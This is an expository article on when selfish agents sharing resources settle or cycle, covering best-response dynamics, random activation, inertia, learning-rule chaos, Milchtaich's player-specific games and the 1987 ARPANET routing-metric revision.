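For rules that look back k steps, Jaggard and colleagues treat each block of k steps as a single step. They call the proof a valency argument, after a method that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson used in 1985 to show that no protocol can guarantee agreement among processes if even one may fail. The theorem about games involves no failures or lost messages, and play continues because the agents' rules are so simple.

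### Why both conditions are needed

Jaggard and colleagues show by example that the theorem fails without self-independence. A single agent has two choices, α and β, and always repeats its current one. Both choices are therefore stable, and the agent always settles.

The example for bounded recall has two agents with the same two choices, α and β. Agent 2 copies agent 1. Agent 1 picks β if agent 2 has ever switched from α to β, and otherwise picks α. Both agents therefore end up at β if that switch ever happens and at α if it doesn't. Play settles under every fair schedule, even though it can rest at two profiles. Agent 1 needs to remember only whether the switch has happened, but it may have happened arbitrarily long ago, so a limit on the amount of memory can't replace the limit on how far back an agent looks.

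A similar rule would end the cycle between servers A and B. If agent 1 never moves again after its first move, agent 2 soon finds the other server empty and stays there. But agent 1 would also ignore a server that became free later.

### Possible and likely cycles

In the theorem, the agents that move at each step are chosen adversarially to keep play going. The theorem therefore proves that cycling is possible, but doesn't give its probability. If nothing in a real system favours such a schedule, the system may almost never follow it.

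*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies how often play cycles when all players act at every step and the potential's values are random. With two players and enough choices, play almost always ends in a cycle of length two. The paper's bound on the time needed for a 99% chance of reaching the cycle is about 16 steps, and it does not grow as the players get more choices.

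Simultaneous play between two players consists of two interleaved games. Player 1's choice at step 3 responds to player 2's choice at step 2, which responds to player 1's choice at step 1, and so on. The remaining choices form a second chain of the same kind. Within each chain, the players in effect take turns, so the potential rises until the chain reaches an equilibrium. If both chains reach the same equilibrium, play settles. Otherwise, play alternates forever between two profiles, each of which combines player 1's choice from one equilibrium with player 2's choice from the other. In the server game, the chains from (A, A) end at (A, B) and (B, A), so play alternates between (A, A) and (B, B).

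With three or four players, their simulations gave the opposite result. In random potential games with 50 choices per player, simultaneous play usually reached an equilibrium quickly. The same was true when the players' payoffs were highly correlated but not identical. The researchers have not proved this for three or more players.

These results don't apply to identical agents on equal servers, whose payoffs are far from random. Suppose an even number of agents share two equal servers and all act at every step. Unless they start evenly split, everyone on the fuller server moves to the emptier one and nobody moves the other way, because the agents all respond to the same loads in the same way. The whole group then moves back and forth indefinitely. If each agent starts on a random server, the chance of this cycling rises with the number of agents, from 50% for two to 62.5% for four and about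 75% for ten.

### Checking whether a system always settles

An operator might want to test in advance whether a system settles under every fair schedule. Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues prove in *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync* (2013) that this problem is PSPACE-complete even if best responses are unique, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the number of agents is fixed, however, an algorithm can search all the profiles for a fair loop in polynomial time.

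Jaggard and colleagues show that if n agents each have just two choices and know only their own rule, they may have to exchange on the order of 2ⁿ bits to find out whether they always settle.

If news of a move can also arrive late, checking whether the system settles becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Engelberg and colleagues prove this for systems of 11 agents. Any number of messages can be in transit, so the message queues can serve as a computer's memory and the agents' responses as its program. Checking whether the system settles is then as hard as checking whether a program halts on every input.

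They also find a simple answer for two classes of games, even when messages arrive late. If best responses are unique and there are either only two agents or only two choices per agent, the system always settles if and only if the game is dominance-solvable. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly deleting choices that are never a best response leaves a single profile. The game with servers A and B fails this test because each server is the best response to the other.

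Engelberg and colleagues leave open whether the general problem is easier for potential games. The non-convergence theorem already solves that problem for many of them, because any game with unique best responses and several equilibria fails to settle under at least one fair schedule.

### Letting one agent move at a time

A lock or a circulating token restores the full guarantee. If agent 1 gets the lock first, it moves from A to B and releases the lock. Agent 2 then reads the loads, sees that it has nothing to gain, and stays on A.

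An agent must keep the lock until its move appears in the measured loads, or the next agent may act on an old reading. Every agent must also get the lock eventually, and the system needs a way to recover it from an agent that crashes. The lock slows the system, since a thousand agents must queue to make decisions that may each take only a moment.

### Acting at random

Agents can also avoid collisions without a lock if each decides at random whether to act. Suppose both agents are on A, and each acts with probability p in each round, independently of the other. They settle as soon as exactly one moves, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 1/2 this probability is 1/2, so they settle in two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still together after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. They take 5.6 rounds on average with p = 0.9 and about 50 with p = 0.99, and they never settle with p =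 1.

Random activation leads to an equilibrium in every finite potential game. If each agent's probability of acting is strictly between 0 and 1, there is always some chance that agents will move one at a time over the next few steps and follow an improvement path to an equilibrium. They therefore reach an equilibrium with probability 1, as they do when they move in a random order. Engelberg and colleagues note that random activation guarantees this if and only if the game is weakly acyclic.

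Settling may take a very long time if p is too high for the size of the group. Suppose ten agents share two equal servers, split six to four. To balance the load, exactly one of the six must move. With p = 1/2, the chance of this is only 9%, and on average three move, which leaves the servers at three and seven. With p = 1/6, the chance is 40%.

Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, work out how low p, the probability that an agent acts in a given step, should be. In their basic model, each agent in a network picks one of two colours and wants to match as many neighbours as possible. The potential is the number of links between agents of different colours. An agent that gains by switching lowers the potential by at least 1 if it moves alone, but neighbours that switch in the same step can cancel this. If each agent has at most Δ neighbours,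 the expected loss from such collisions is at most Δp per mover, so the potential falls on average as long as p is below 1/Δ. If p is at most (1 − ε)/Δ, the expected time to settle is at most on the order of M/(pε), where M is the initial potential.

Penna and Viennot extend the result to games in which each pair of neighbours plays its own potential game, with a weighted count of neighbours in place of Δ. Agents on two equal servers fit this description because all agents are neighbours and each wants to differ from as many others as it can. Penna and Viennot also prove that if agents ignore the number of their neighbours when choosing p, the time to settle can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Agents can settle faster if they first announce that they want to switch, and then switch with a probability inversely proportional to the number of neighbours who also want to switch.

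The random draws must be independent. If both agents wait a fixed two seconds before each move, they still collide, and so do two copies of a program that start from the same random seed. Deployed software also uses randomised retry delays to keep programs from acting at the same moment.

### Inertia

An agent has inertia if it has a positive chance of keeping its current choice even when a better one is available. Inertia has much the same effect as random activation, but the randomness is part of the agent's own rule, so it works even if a common signal wakes all the agents at once. The non-convergence theorem doesn't apply to such agents because their behaviour is random and depends on their own current choice.

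Inertia also helps agents that respond to a record of past play. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, each agent tracks how often every other agent has made each choice and best-responds to those frequencies, which is demanding in a large system. Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, study a lighter version in which each agent tracks only how well each of its own choices would have done on average against what the others actually did. They prove that with inertia this rule converges to an equilibrium in all generalised ordinal potential games, whether the agents weight all past rounds equally or favour recent ones. They apply it to drivers choosing routes through a road network.

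Swenson, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed Inertial Best-Response Dynamics*, extend such results to agents that can communicate only with their neighbours in a network, such as drones dividing targets among themselves by short-range radio. Each agent keeps its choice with probability ρ and otherwise best-responds to its estimate of what the others are doing. The agents reach an equilibrium with probability one, in finite expected time, under three conditions:

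- the game is weakly acyclic;
- every equilibrium is strict, which means that any agent that left it alone would lose;
- if the agents repeat the same profile for some fixed number of rounds T, their estimates become accurate enough for them to find their true best responses.

The proof relies on inertia. With some positive probability, all n agents repeat their actions for T rounds, after which they know their true best responses. The probability that one particular agent then moves while the others stay is at least ρⁿ⁻¹(1 − ρ). A sequence of such events takes play along a best-response path to an equilibrium, and once the agents have repeated a strict equilibrium for long enough, none of them has a reason to leave. The probability of the whole sequence has a lower bound above zero from any starting point, so it eventually happens.

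This lower bound is tiny for large groups. With ten agents and ρ = 1/2, it is 1 in 1,024 for a single step of the path and about 1 in 10¹⁵ for five steps in a row. Agents usually settle much sooner than the bound implies, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will settle in a practical amount of time.

When the six agents have settled at 4, 1, 1, an agent on server 1 could move to server 2 without waiting longer. If two of them move together, each waits 6 seconds there, and the agents are no longer in equilibrium. A rule that agents move only for a strict gain prevents this.

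### Learning rules that overshoot

Agents may adjust gradually instead of jumping to a best response. Under the multiplicative weights rule, an agent keeps a probability for each server and uses these probabilities to choose one at random. After each round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that decreases with the server's expected cost C, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The factor is 1 − εC in the linear version and (1 − ε)^C in the exponential version. The step size ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent reacts.

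The linear and exponential versions have similar guarantees for a single learner but can behave very differently when agents share servers, as Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) show in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*. Their example has two agents and two equal servers, A and B. A server's cost is half the number of its users, and ε is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, which is almost 1. Suppose both agents currently choose A with probability 0.2. Each agent's expected cost is then 0.6 on A and 0.9 on B. The linear version multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 4, which moves both agents to a probability of 0.5. The exponential version multiplies the odds by about 20, so both overshoot to 0.83.

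If both agents start with the same probability of choosing server A, the exponential rule leads them from almost every starting point into a cycle in which both choose A with a probability of about 0.14 in one round and 0.86 in the next. They then choose the same server about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if each tossed a fair coin. Under the linear rule, both probabilities settle at one half. This is a mixed equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its probabilities, but the agents still switch servers and collide in half of all rounds.

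Palaiopanos and colleagues find a cycle of length three in a second example, where one server costs 1.4 times as much as the other at the same load and ε is even closer to 1. A theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that the system is chaotic by a standard definition: it has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points from which the probabilities never approach any cycle.

They also prove that the linear rule converges in all congestion games, even when all agents update at once and use different step sizes, as long as the factors 1 − εC stay positive. The expected value of Φ then falls at every step until the probabilities stop changing. The exponential rule also converges if ε is small enough, but how small depends on the game.

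The same problem occurs in very large populations, where a single agent has a negligible effect on the load. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that common learning rules, including a form of gradient descent, can become chaotic in such populations even when the game has only one equilibrium. When costs grow as the pth power of the load, the average cost over time can be 2ᵖ times the optimum. The factor is the same when a whole population crowds onto one of two equal routes instead of splitting evenly. With p = 4, everyone's cost is then 16 times as high. To guarantee convergence, agents must scale their step sizes down by the highest congestion that could occur, which makes them respond very slowly to the delays they actually meet.

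Whether a step is too large also depends on the units in which delay is measured. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) analyses a population that uses multiplicative weights to choose between a route that slows down with traffic and one with a fixed delay. With a large constant step, play becomes chaotic. The dynamics depend only on the product of the step size and the delays, so switching from seconds to milliseconds makes each step a thousand times larger. An agent that learns well from delays in seconds may therefore never settle if it receives the same delays in milliseconds.

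## Routing on old delay measurements: the ARPANET, 1979 to 1987

Agents that have only old measurements of the loads can cycle even if they take turns. The ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, had both this problem and the problem of simultaneous moves. Its switching computers, or nodes, chose routes using delay reports that could be tens of seconds old. Under heavy load, traffic swung from one link to another until July 1987, when engineers changed how nodes calculated link costs.

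### How the 1979 routing worked

The ARPANET's first routing method, designed in 1969, rated each link by the length of its queue at a single instant. Queues changed so quickly that this was a poor guide to delay, and packets sometimes travelled in loops. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes the method that replaced this one in May 1979.

1. For every packet it forwarded, a node measured the time the packet spent waiting and being processed. It then added fixed figures for the time needed to transmit the packet and carry it along the line.
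2. The node averaged these delays over ten seconds for each of its outgoing links. The average was the link's cost, subject to a minimum so that an idle link never had a cost of zero.
3. If the cost differed enough from the last reported one, the node sent the new cost to all other nodes. Otherwise it lowered the threshold for the next report, so that it never went more than 50 seconds without sending one.
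4. Every node had a map of the whole network with the latest costs, and computed the cheapest path to every other node. It sent all packets for the same destination out on the same link.

This method assumes that the delay in the last period predicts the delay after all nodes have rerouted. That holds in light traffic, when packets hardly queue and the delay is mostly transmission and travel time. In heavy traffic, the delay depends mainly on the queues, which change when nodes reroute.

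### How traffic swung between links

Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. If most of the traffic between the regions happens to use A, packets queue there, and the next reports show a high delay on A and a low one on B. All nodes then recompute their routes, and most or all of the traffic moves to B. Ten seconds later, the reports show the reverse, and the traffic moves back to A. It keeps alternating between the links until traffic subsides.

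Three features of the method made the swings large. First, reported delays varied widely. The delay reported for a busy 56 kb/s link could be 20 times that for an idle one, and the delay for a busy 9.6 kb/s link could be 127 times that for an idle 56 kb/s link. Second, a link's reported delay could change by any amount from one report to the next. Third, all nodes rerouted at nearly the same time, because new reports crossed the network in much less than a second and nodes gave priority to processing them.

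Lecture slides from the University of Michigan's *Advanced Computer Networks* course show how a single delay report can reroute several flows. Traffic from node A to node E takes 8 units of time via B and 15 via D, while traffic from A to F takes 27 via B and 31 via D. If the delay on the link from A to B rises from 5 to 13, the routes via B take 16 and 35, so both flows move to D. Once they leave, the delay on the link falls to 8, and both flows return to B.

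In the two-region example, the swings leave half the capacity between the regions unused at any moment. They also spread congestion, send packets on needlessly long routes, and trigger more reports, which take up bandwidth and processing time.

The network had an equilibrium, at which a link's cost attracted just enough traffic to produce the same cost again. In Khanna and Zinky's model of a typical link under heavy load, the cost converges to this equilibrium if it starts nearby. But a small disturbance can push it out of that range, and the link then alternates between overloaded and idle.

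### How close this is to a congestion game

We can treat each flow of packets between two nodes as an agent, the links as resources and delay as the quantity each agent minimizes. If all flows carried the same amount of traffic, this would be a congestion game, and flows that rerouted one at a time using current delays would settle.

The ARPANET's flows carried unequal traffic, so the number of flows on a link did not determine its delay. The inequality matters less if each flow is tiny compared with the capacity of a link, because traffic then behaves like a fluid. The fluid version of the game has a potential similar to Rosenthal's: the sum over all links of ∫₀ˣ c(z) dz, where x is the link's current traffic and c(z) is its delay when it carries traffic z.

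Old reports and simultaneous rerouting were more serious departures, and making the nodes take turns would not have been enough. If they had taken turns between two reports, each would still have acted on the high delay reported for A and moved its traffic to B, however full B had become. Taking turns could have worked only if each node waited for a new report that included the previous move, as with the lock in the previous section. With ten-second measurements, 100 flows would have needed more than 16 minutes to take one turn each.

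### The 1987 revision

Khanna and Zinky, of the contractor BBN, kept the route computation and changed only how nodes calculated the link metric they reported. The new calculation had four steps.

1. The node converts the measured delay into an estimate of how fully the link is used. It relies on a standard queueing model, in which delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u) when a fraction u of the capacity is in use.
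2. It averages this estimate with the previous average, giving each a weight of one half.
3. It converts the result into a cost. For an ordinary 56 kb/s land line, the cost is 30 units up to 50% use and then rises in a straight line, to at most 90.
4. It limits the change since the last report to a little more than 15 units. It also doesn't report changes smaller than a little under 15 units.

An idle link of this type has a cost of 30 units, which counts as one hop. A busy link's cost is therefore never higher than that of a detour with two extra hops, and it takes about four reports to rise from the minimum to the maximum. The table shows how much flatter the new cost is, leaving out the time packets spend travelling along the line.

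| Share of capacity in use | Old cost, relative to an idle link | New cost, relative to an idle link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | at most 3 |

To estimate how traffic would respond, Khanna and Zinky used the ARPANET's layout and its peak-hour traffic from July 1987. If an average link was 75% full, the old cost of 4 would drive away over 90% of its traffic, while the new cost of 2 would drive away less than 30%. Routes with only slightly longer alternatives would leave first.

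A new link starts at its maximum cost so that it attracts traffic gradually. Each link's cost can also rise by one unit more than it can fall, which makes the costs of similar links diverge, so fewer paths tie exactly. When paths are tied, a tiny change in cost can move a large amount of traffic.

Measurements from peak hours before and after the change show a large improvement.

| | May 1987 | August 1987 |
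|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kb/s) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (ms) | 635 | 339 |
| Average path taken (hops) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Shortest possible path (hops) | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by nearly half although the network carried 13% more traffic. Part of the drop came from the August traffic itself, whose shortest possible paths were 18% shorter, but Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the improvement to the new routing metric. The paths taken also came closer to the shortest possible ones, and the number of packets dropped because of congestion fell sharply just after the change. Khanna and Zinky estimate that the revision raised the network's effective capacity by 25%.

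Some routes still did not settle after the revision. Link costs could oscillate around the equilibrium, though within limits that kept a link from losing all its traffic. Nodes also continued to reroute simultaneously. Staggering their updates would have required extensive changes to how the network forwarded packets, because a packet carried only its destination, not its whole route, and nodes with different information could have sent it round in a loop.

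### Choosing a server from an old list

Old information causes similar trouble when agents send new requests instead of moving existing ones. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* studies a large pool of servers whose queue lengths appear on a bulletin board updated every T seconds. Tasks arrive at random, and each stays in the queue it joins. If every task joins the shortest queue on the board, the servers with the shortest queues at the last update receive all the new tasks until the next update. Dahlin calls this a "herd effect".

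Suppose tasks arrive at 90% of the rate that the servers can handle, and 5% of the servers appear idle. If every task goes to one of those servers, each receives 18 tasks in the time it takes to complete one. Mitzenmacher finds that it is often much better for each task to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter posted queue. Each apparently idle server then receives only about 1.8 tasks in that time. No server can receive more than twice the average, however few appear idle, because a task can join only one of the two servers it picks.

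Tasks could also ignore the board and choose a server at random. They would then never herd, but Dahlin points out that they might give up the chance to avoid heavily loaded machines.

### How slowly agents must shift

*Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) also uses a bulletin board, but its agents can change routes repeatedly. Each of the very many agents has a negligible share of the traffic and reconsiders its route at random times. If agents always switch to the path with the lower posted delay, traffic oscillates no matter how often the board is updated.

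Scherrer, Legner and colleagues (2020), in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, calculate how far traffic swings between two equal paths when information is always exactly T seconds old. Suppose each agent reconsiders r times per second on average. When the traffic becomes evenly split, agents don't learn this for another T seconds, so they keep leaving the path that used to be busier. Its share falls from 1/2 to ½e^(−rT) before the flow reverses. With r = 0.3 and T = 2, each path's share swings between 27% and 73% about every 6.5 seconds. With T = 1, it still swings between 37% and 63%.

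Agents can avoid this by switching less readily when the gain is small. Suppose an agent compares its path, which has posted delay ℓ₁, with another that has a lower posted delay ℓ₂. It switches with probability at most α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂), where α measures how strongly it reacts. Let β be the steepest rate at which delay rises with traffic, and T the time between updates. Fischer (2007), in *Dynamic Selfish Routing*, proves that traffic converges to an equilibrium if α is small enough in proportion to 1/(βT), that is, if

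αβT ≤ κ,

where κ is a constant that depends on the network and on how often agents reconsider. If information is twice as old, or delay rises twice as steeply, agents must react half as strongly. But for any finite T and any limit on the slope, there is some rate of switching that lets them settle.

We can see why with two equal paths, each with a delay of β times its share of the traffic. Suppose the busier path has a share of ½ + x when the board is updated, so the posted delays differ by 2βx. An agent on that path reconsiders about rT times before the next update, and each time switches with probability at most 2αβx. The share of traffic that moves is therefore less than 2αβrTx. Moving x would balance the paths, and moving 2x would make the other path busier by the same amount. So if αβrT is at most 1, the imbalance shrinks with every update, and if it is at most 1/2, the agents never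 overshoot.

The fluid potential in this example is β(¼ + x²). It may rise between updates if agents overshoot, but it is lower at each update than at the last. If agents instead always switch to the better path, the share that moves doesn't shrink with x, so near balance they overshoot by more than the original imbalance.

Simulations by Scherrer and colleagues show the same pattern when information has a constant age of 2 and r and β are both 1. With α = 0.1, the traffic approaches an even split without overshooting. With α = 0.5, it overshoots but settles, and with α = 1 it oscillates indefinitely.

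The ARPANET's nodes did not follow such a rule, because they always took the lowest-cost path. The revision had a similar effect by making the reported cost rise less steeply and limiting how much it could change per report. Fewer routes then switched at once, because some had much longer alternatives than others. But many alternatives were equally long, so a small change in cost could still move a lot of traffic and cause some oscillation.

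### Agents that choose their own rule

The episode shows that a real network can oscillate when its nodes follow old delay reports, and that better reports can largely fix the problem. It doesn't show that agents with their own interests would accept the fix, because all ARPANET nodes ran the same routing program and BBN could change the costs they used. The new costs sometimes sent packets along slower paths, because BBN wanted to give the average route a good path rather than every route the best one. An agent that cared only about its own packets could have gained by measuring the delays itself and ignoring the reported costs.

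Scherrer and colleagues find the same problem with Fischer and Vöcking's rule. If everyone else shifts slowly, the less crowded path stays faster for some time, and an agent that switches to it at once gets the lower delay for longer. Since every agent has this incentive, the slow rule is not an equilibrium when agents can choose their own rules. Even when the slow rule overshoots before settling, an agent can do better by using a different rule.

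Scherrer and colleagues therefore propose that network operators enforce gradual movement. In one scheme, called FLOSS, agents must register for a path, and the network drops packets from agents that use a path without registering. Agents may always renew their registration, but only a limited share can move to the faster path in each period, so that it doesn't become the slower one. If two equal paths carry 60% and 40% of the traffic, at most a sixth of the agents on the busier path may move, which would balance the two. Agents on the faster path have no reason to leave, and the others cannot gain by moving without permission.

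Under this scheme, agents cannot leave a failed path until the network detects the failure and lifts the restriction. An alternative called CROSS lets agents switch paths but requires them to do extra computation.

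## Agents that value the same tools differently

Agents that value the same tools differently can cycle even if they move one at a time and always know the current loads, because their game may have no potential. But if each agent uses one tool and all agents add the same load, an equilibrium always exists, and agents that move in a random order reach one with probability 1.

Milchtaich proved this in a 1996 paper on player-specific payoffs. Each of n agents picks one of r tools. An agent's payoff depends on the tool it picks and how many agents use that tool, and never rises as that number grows. Every agent may have its own payoff function for each tool, so one may prefer a crowded fast tool to an empty slow one while another prefers the reverse.

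### Two tools

If there are only two tools, the game has the finite improvement property (FIP) whatever the agents' tastes. To see why, suppose that a series of profitable moves formed a loop. At some step, an agent moves to tool 2 and brings it to its largest number of users in the loop. This agent prefers tool 2 at its fullest to tool 1 at its emptiest, counting itself as a user in both cases. In the rest of the loop, tool 2 is never fuller and tool 1 never emptier, so the agent never gains by going back. But the loop can't close unless the agent goes back, which is a contradiction.

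Milchtaich's motivating example comes from ecology. In 1979, Manfred Milinski fed six sticklebacks at the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food supplied at each end, so no fish could eat more by changing ends.

### Three agents that cycle

With three tools, even two agents can cycle through profitable moves if they sometimes switch to a tool that is better than their current one but not the best available. If they always choose the best available tool, they eventually settle, because an agent that moves to a tool can harm the other only if the other is already using it. If the other then leaves, the tool is less crowded than when the first agent chose it, so it remains the first agent's best choice.

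Three agents can cycle even if they always play best responses. In Milchtaich's numerical example, agent i receives −10 from tool i, so it avoids that tool. From any other tool j, it receives ((j − i) mod 3)(1/n − 2/3) when n agents use the tool. Each agent therefore has a favourite tool and a second choice.

| | Favourite | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | tool 3 | tool 2 |
| Agent 2 | tool 1 | tool 3 |
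| Agent 3 | tool 2 | tool 1 |
| Payoff if alone | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff if two agents share it | −1/3 | −1/6 |

An agent prefers its favourite tool when it would have either one to itself, but prefers its second choice when it would have to share either one. Suppose agent 1 starts on tool 2 and agents 2 and 3 start on tool 1, which we write as (2, 1, 1). The agents can then repeat the following six moves forever.

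| Profile | Next move in the cycle | Mover's payoff | Gain | Move that would end the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | agent 1 to tool 3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 | agent 2 to tool 3 |
| (3, 1, 1) | agent 2 to tool 3 | −1/3 to −1/6 | 1/6 | agent 3 to tool 2 |
| (3, 3, 1) | agent 3 to tool 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 | agent 1 to tool 2 |
| (3, 3, 2) | agent 1 to tool 2 | −1/3 to −1/6 | 1/6 | agent 2 to tool 1 |
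| (2, 3, 2) | agent 2 to tool 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 | agent 3 to tool 1 |
| (2, 1, 2) | agent 3 to tool 1 | −1/3 to −1/6 | 1/6 | agent 1 to tool 3 |

The last move in the cycle returns to (2, 1, 1). A generalised ordinal potential would have to rise on each of the six moves and end at its starting value, so this game has none.

The game has two equilibria, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1). In the first, every agent has its favourite tool to itself and receives 2/3. In the second, every agent has its second choice to itself and receives 1/3. No agent can do better by switching from the second equilibrium, because its favourite is occupied and would give it only −1/3.

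The cycle never reaches either equilibrium, although it is always one move away. At every profile in the cycle, exactly two agents can gain by moving. One agent's move continues the cycle, and the other agent would end it by moving to the empty tool.

The agents move in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, so a token passed in this order can keep them cycling. In a potential game, such a token guarantees that play stops. Here, passing the token in the opposite direction would end the cycle within two turns. Letting the agent with the most to gain go next would end it immediately, since the moves to the empty tool gain 2/3 or 5/6.

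### Why an equilibrium always exists

Milchtaich proves that an equilibrium exists by adding the agents one at a time. Suppose the agents already present are in equilibrium, and a newcomer joins its best tool. Only the agents already on that tool are worse off, so only they may want to leave. If one of them moves to its best alternative, someone on that tool may then want to leave.

This chain must end because no agent moves twice. When an agent moves, its new tool has one extra user, counting itself, and any other tool would also have at least one extra user if the agent went there. Later moves never make its tool more crowded than that, so it has no reason to leave. Adding the kth agent therefore takes at most k moves, including the newcomer's own, and building an equilibrium for all n agents takes at most n(n + 1)/2 moves, or 55 for ten agents.

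The argument also applies when a new agent joins a settled pool. If agents move one at a time, in any order, and play best responses, the pool settles again within n moves.

Like a single arrival, a single departure can't start a cycle in a settled pool. The departing agent leaves a free place, and other agents gain only by moving into it. The agent that moves in frees a place at its old tool. Each agent moves only to tools it likes better than its last, so it moves at most r − 1 times before play stops. Several changes at once might start a cycle, as might a new task that changes the agents' preferences.

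These results depend on each agent using one tool. Ackermann (2009) proves in *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games* that when agents need bundles of tools, an equilibrium still exists if each agent's allowed bundles form a matroid, the exchange condition from the second section. No weaker condition on the bundles alone guarantees an equilibrium. The guarantee also requires agents to add equal loads, since Milchtaich gives an example with unequal loads and no equilibrium.

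### Escaping a cycle by moving in random order

Milchtaich shows that the agents can always reach an equilibrium from wherever they start, by a path of at most r·n(n + 1)/2 best responses.

To construct such a path, we let one agent choose its best tool while the others stay in place, then release the others one at a time. When the kth agent is released and moves, it crowds one tool and frees a place on another. The crowding causes a chain of at most k moves, and the free place causes at most k(r − 1) more, so each release takes at most rk moves. Adding these up gives the bound, which with three tools is 18 moves for three agents and 165 for ten.

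The game is therefore weakly acyclic, so by the argument in the first section, agents that move in random order reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

In the three-agent cycle, two agents can gain at each step, and choosing one of them at random has an even chance of ending play. The agents make two moves on average before they settle, and they have a 1 in 64 chance of completing a full lap of six moves.

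The general bound from the first section is much weaker. If we know only that a path of 18 moves exists and that each move has a one-in-three chance of being chosen, the chance of following the path is 1 in 387 million.

### How long a random order takes

In *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, Ackermann and Röglin (2018) study the expected number of moves. They begin with games in which each agent chooses between only two resources, though the pool may have many. We can draw such a game as a graph in which the resources are points and each agent is a line between its two options.

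If the graph is a tree (connected, with no loops), the agents always settle within 2n² best responses, where n is the number of resources. We can build the tree by adding one agent and one new resource at a time, choosing each new resource's cost function to match the new agent's preferences. The agents then behave as if they all had the same cost functions, so the game has a potential.

The simplest graph on which best responses can cycle is a ring with n agents and n resources. They can cycle only if all the agents have preferences like those in Milchtaich's example, with each agent's favourite resource in the same direction around the ring. Milchtaich's game is the smallest case, with n = 3.

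Ackermann and Röglin prove that these games settle after on the order of n² moves when agents move in random order. At every profile that isn't an equilibrium, as many agents want to leave their favourite for their second choice as want to do the reverse. The number of agents on their favourites is therefore equally likely to rise or fall by one at each move. Play stops when this number reaches n or 0, so it changes like the number of coins held by a gambler who bets one at a time on fair tosses until he has all the coins or none.

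If the agents move in a random order and k of the n agents start on their favourites, they always settle, after k(n − k) moves on average. That is 2 moves for the three-agent cycle and 2,500 for 100 agents when half start on their favourites. The chance that they settle at the better equilibrium, where every agent has its favourite, is k/n. Otherwise they settle at the other equilibrium, which is worse for all of them.

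Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that in other games the expected number of moves can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the game, even when each agent uses only one resource. On a ring, a surplus (an overloaded resource) and a shortage (an unused one) can cancel each other out when they meet, and no move creates new ones. They therefore designed a larger game from linked groups of resources, in which two surpluses that meet can produce a new surplus and a new shortage.

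They simulated this game with up to 185 groups, containing about 171,000 agents in total. The average number of moves appeared to grow faster than a polynomial, but they could not prove it. The game is highly artificial, so ordinary pools of agents may settle much sooner.

### The order of moves in random games

Heinrich and colleagues, whose limit results appear in the first section, also simulated smaller games. For each number of players and choices, they generated 10 batches of 1,000 games with independent random payoffs. They started each game at a random profile and had the players best-respond one at a time, either in a fixed rotation or in random order.

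About 63% of large random games have an equilibrium. When three or more players moved in random order, close to 63% of all games reached one, so almost every game that had an equilibrium did. This was true even with few players and choices. When the players moved in a fixed rotation, the share of games that reached an equilibrium fell towards zero as players or choices were added.

Heinrich and colleagues prove that the probability of settling under a fixed rotation falls roughly as 1/√q. If all players have the same number of choices, q is the number of combinations of choices that a player's opponents can make. Players in a rotation start to cycle as soon as one of them faces a combination it has faced before, because it then repeats its earlier response. This usually happens before they reach an equilibrium.

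With two players, the order of turns doesn't affect where they end up, because a player who gets two turns in a row changes nothing on the second, so the players effectively alternate. If each has m choices, the probability that they reach an equilibrium is about √(π/m), or 18% for m = 100. They reach one much more often if they choose at random among the moves that improve their payoff, instead of always taking the best one. Heinrich and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that this method almost always finds an equilibrium in large two-player games that have one.

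Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, count the equilibria and cycles in which two such players can end up when each has m choices. If payoffs are independent, the expected total grows as half the natural logarithm of m. With a million choices each, the total is about seven, and the longest cycle takes on the order of a thousand moves. If the two players always receive the same payoff, they can only end up in an equilibrium, and there are about m/2 equilibria.

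Partial agreement about payoffs may be enough for agents to settle. Karelas and colleagues report a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini about games in which the players' payoffs at each profile are equal with probability p and independent otherwise. For any fixed p above zero, the probability that best responses reach an equilibrium approaches 1 as the game grows.

The order of turns can also be partly random. Heinrich and colleagues had three players move in rotation, with extra turns inserted at random places, and repeated the whole sequence. With longer sequences, play settled more often but took longer to do so.

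Inertia can also help players escape cycles. No rule that relies only on a player's own preferences and the last profile can find an equilibrium in every game that has one. But Johnston and colleagues show that best responses with inertia succeed in nearly all large games that have an equilibrium and at least three players. With three players and very many choices, at most about 1.3% of such games are exceptions, and with four players, at most about 0.002%. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, proves that the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added, if the number of choices stays small relative to the number of players.

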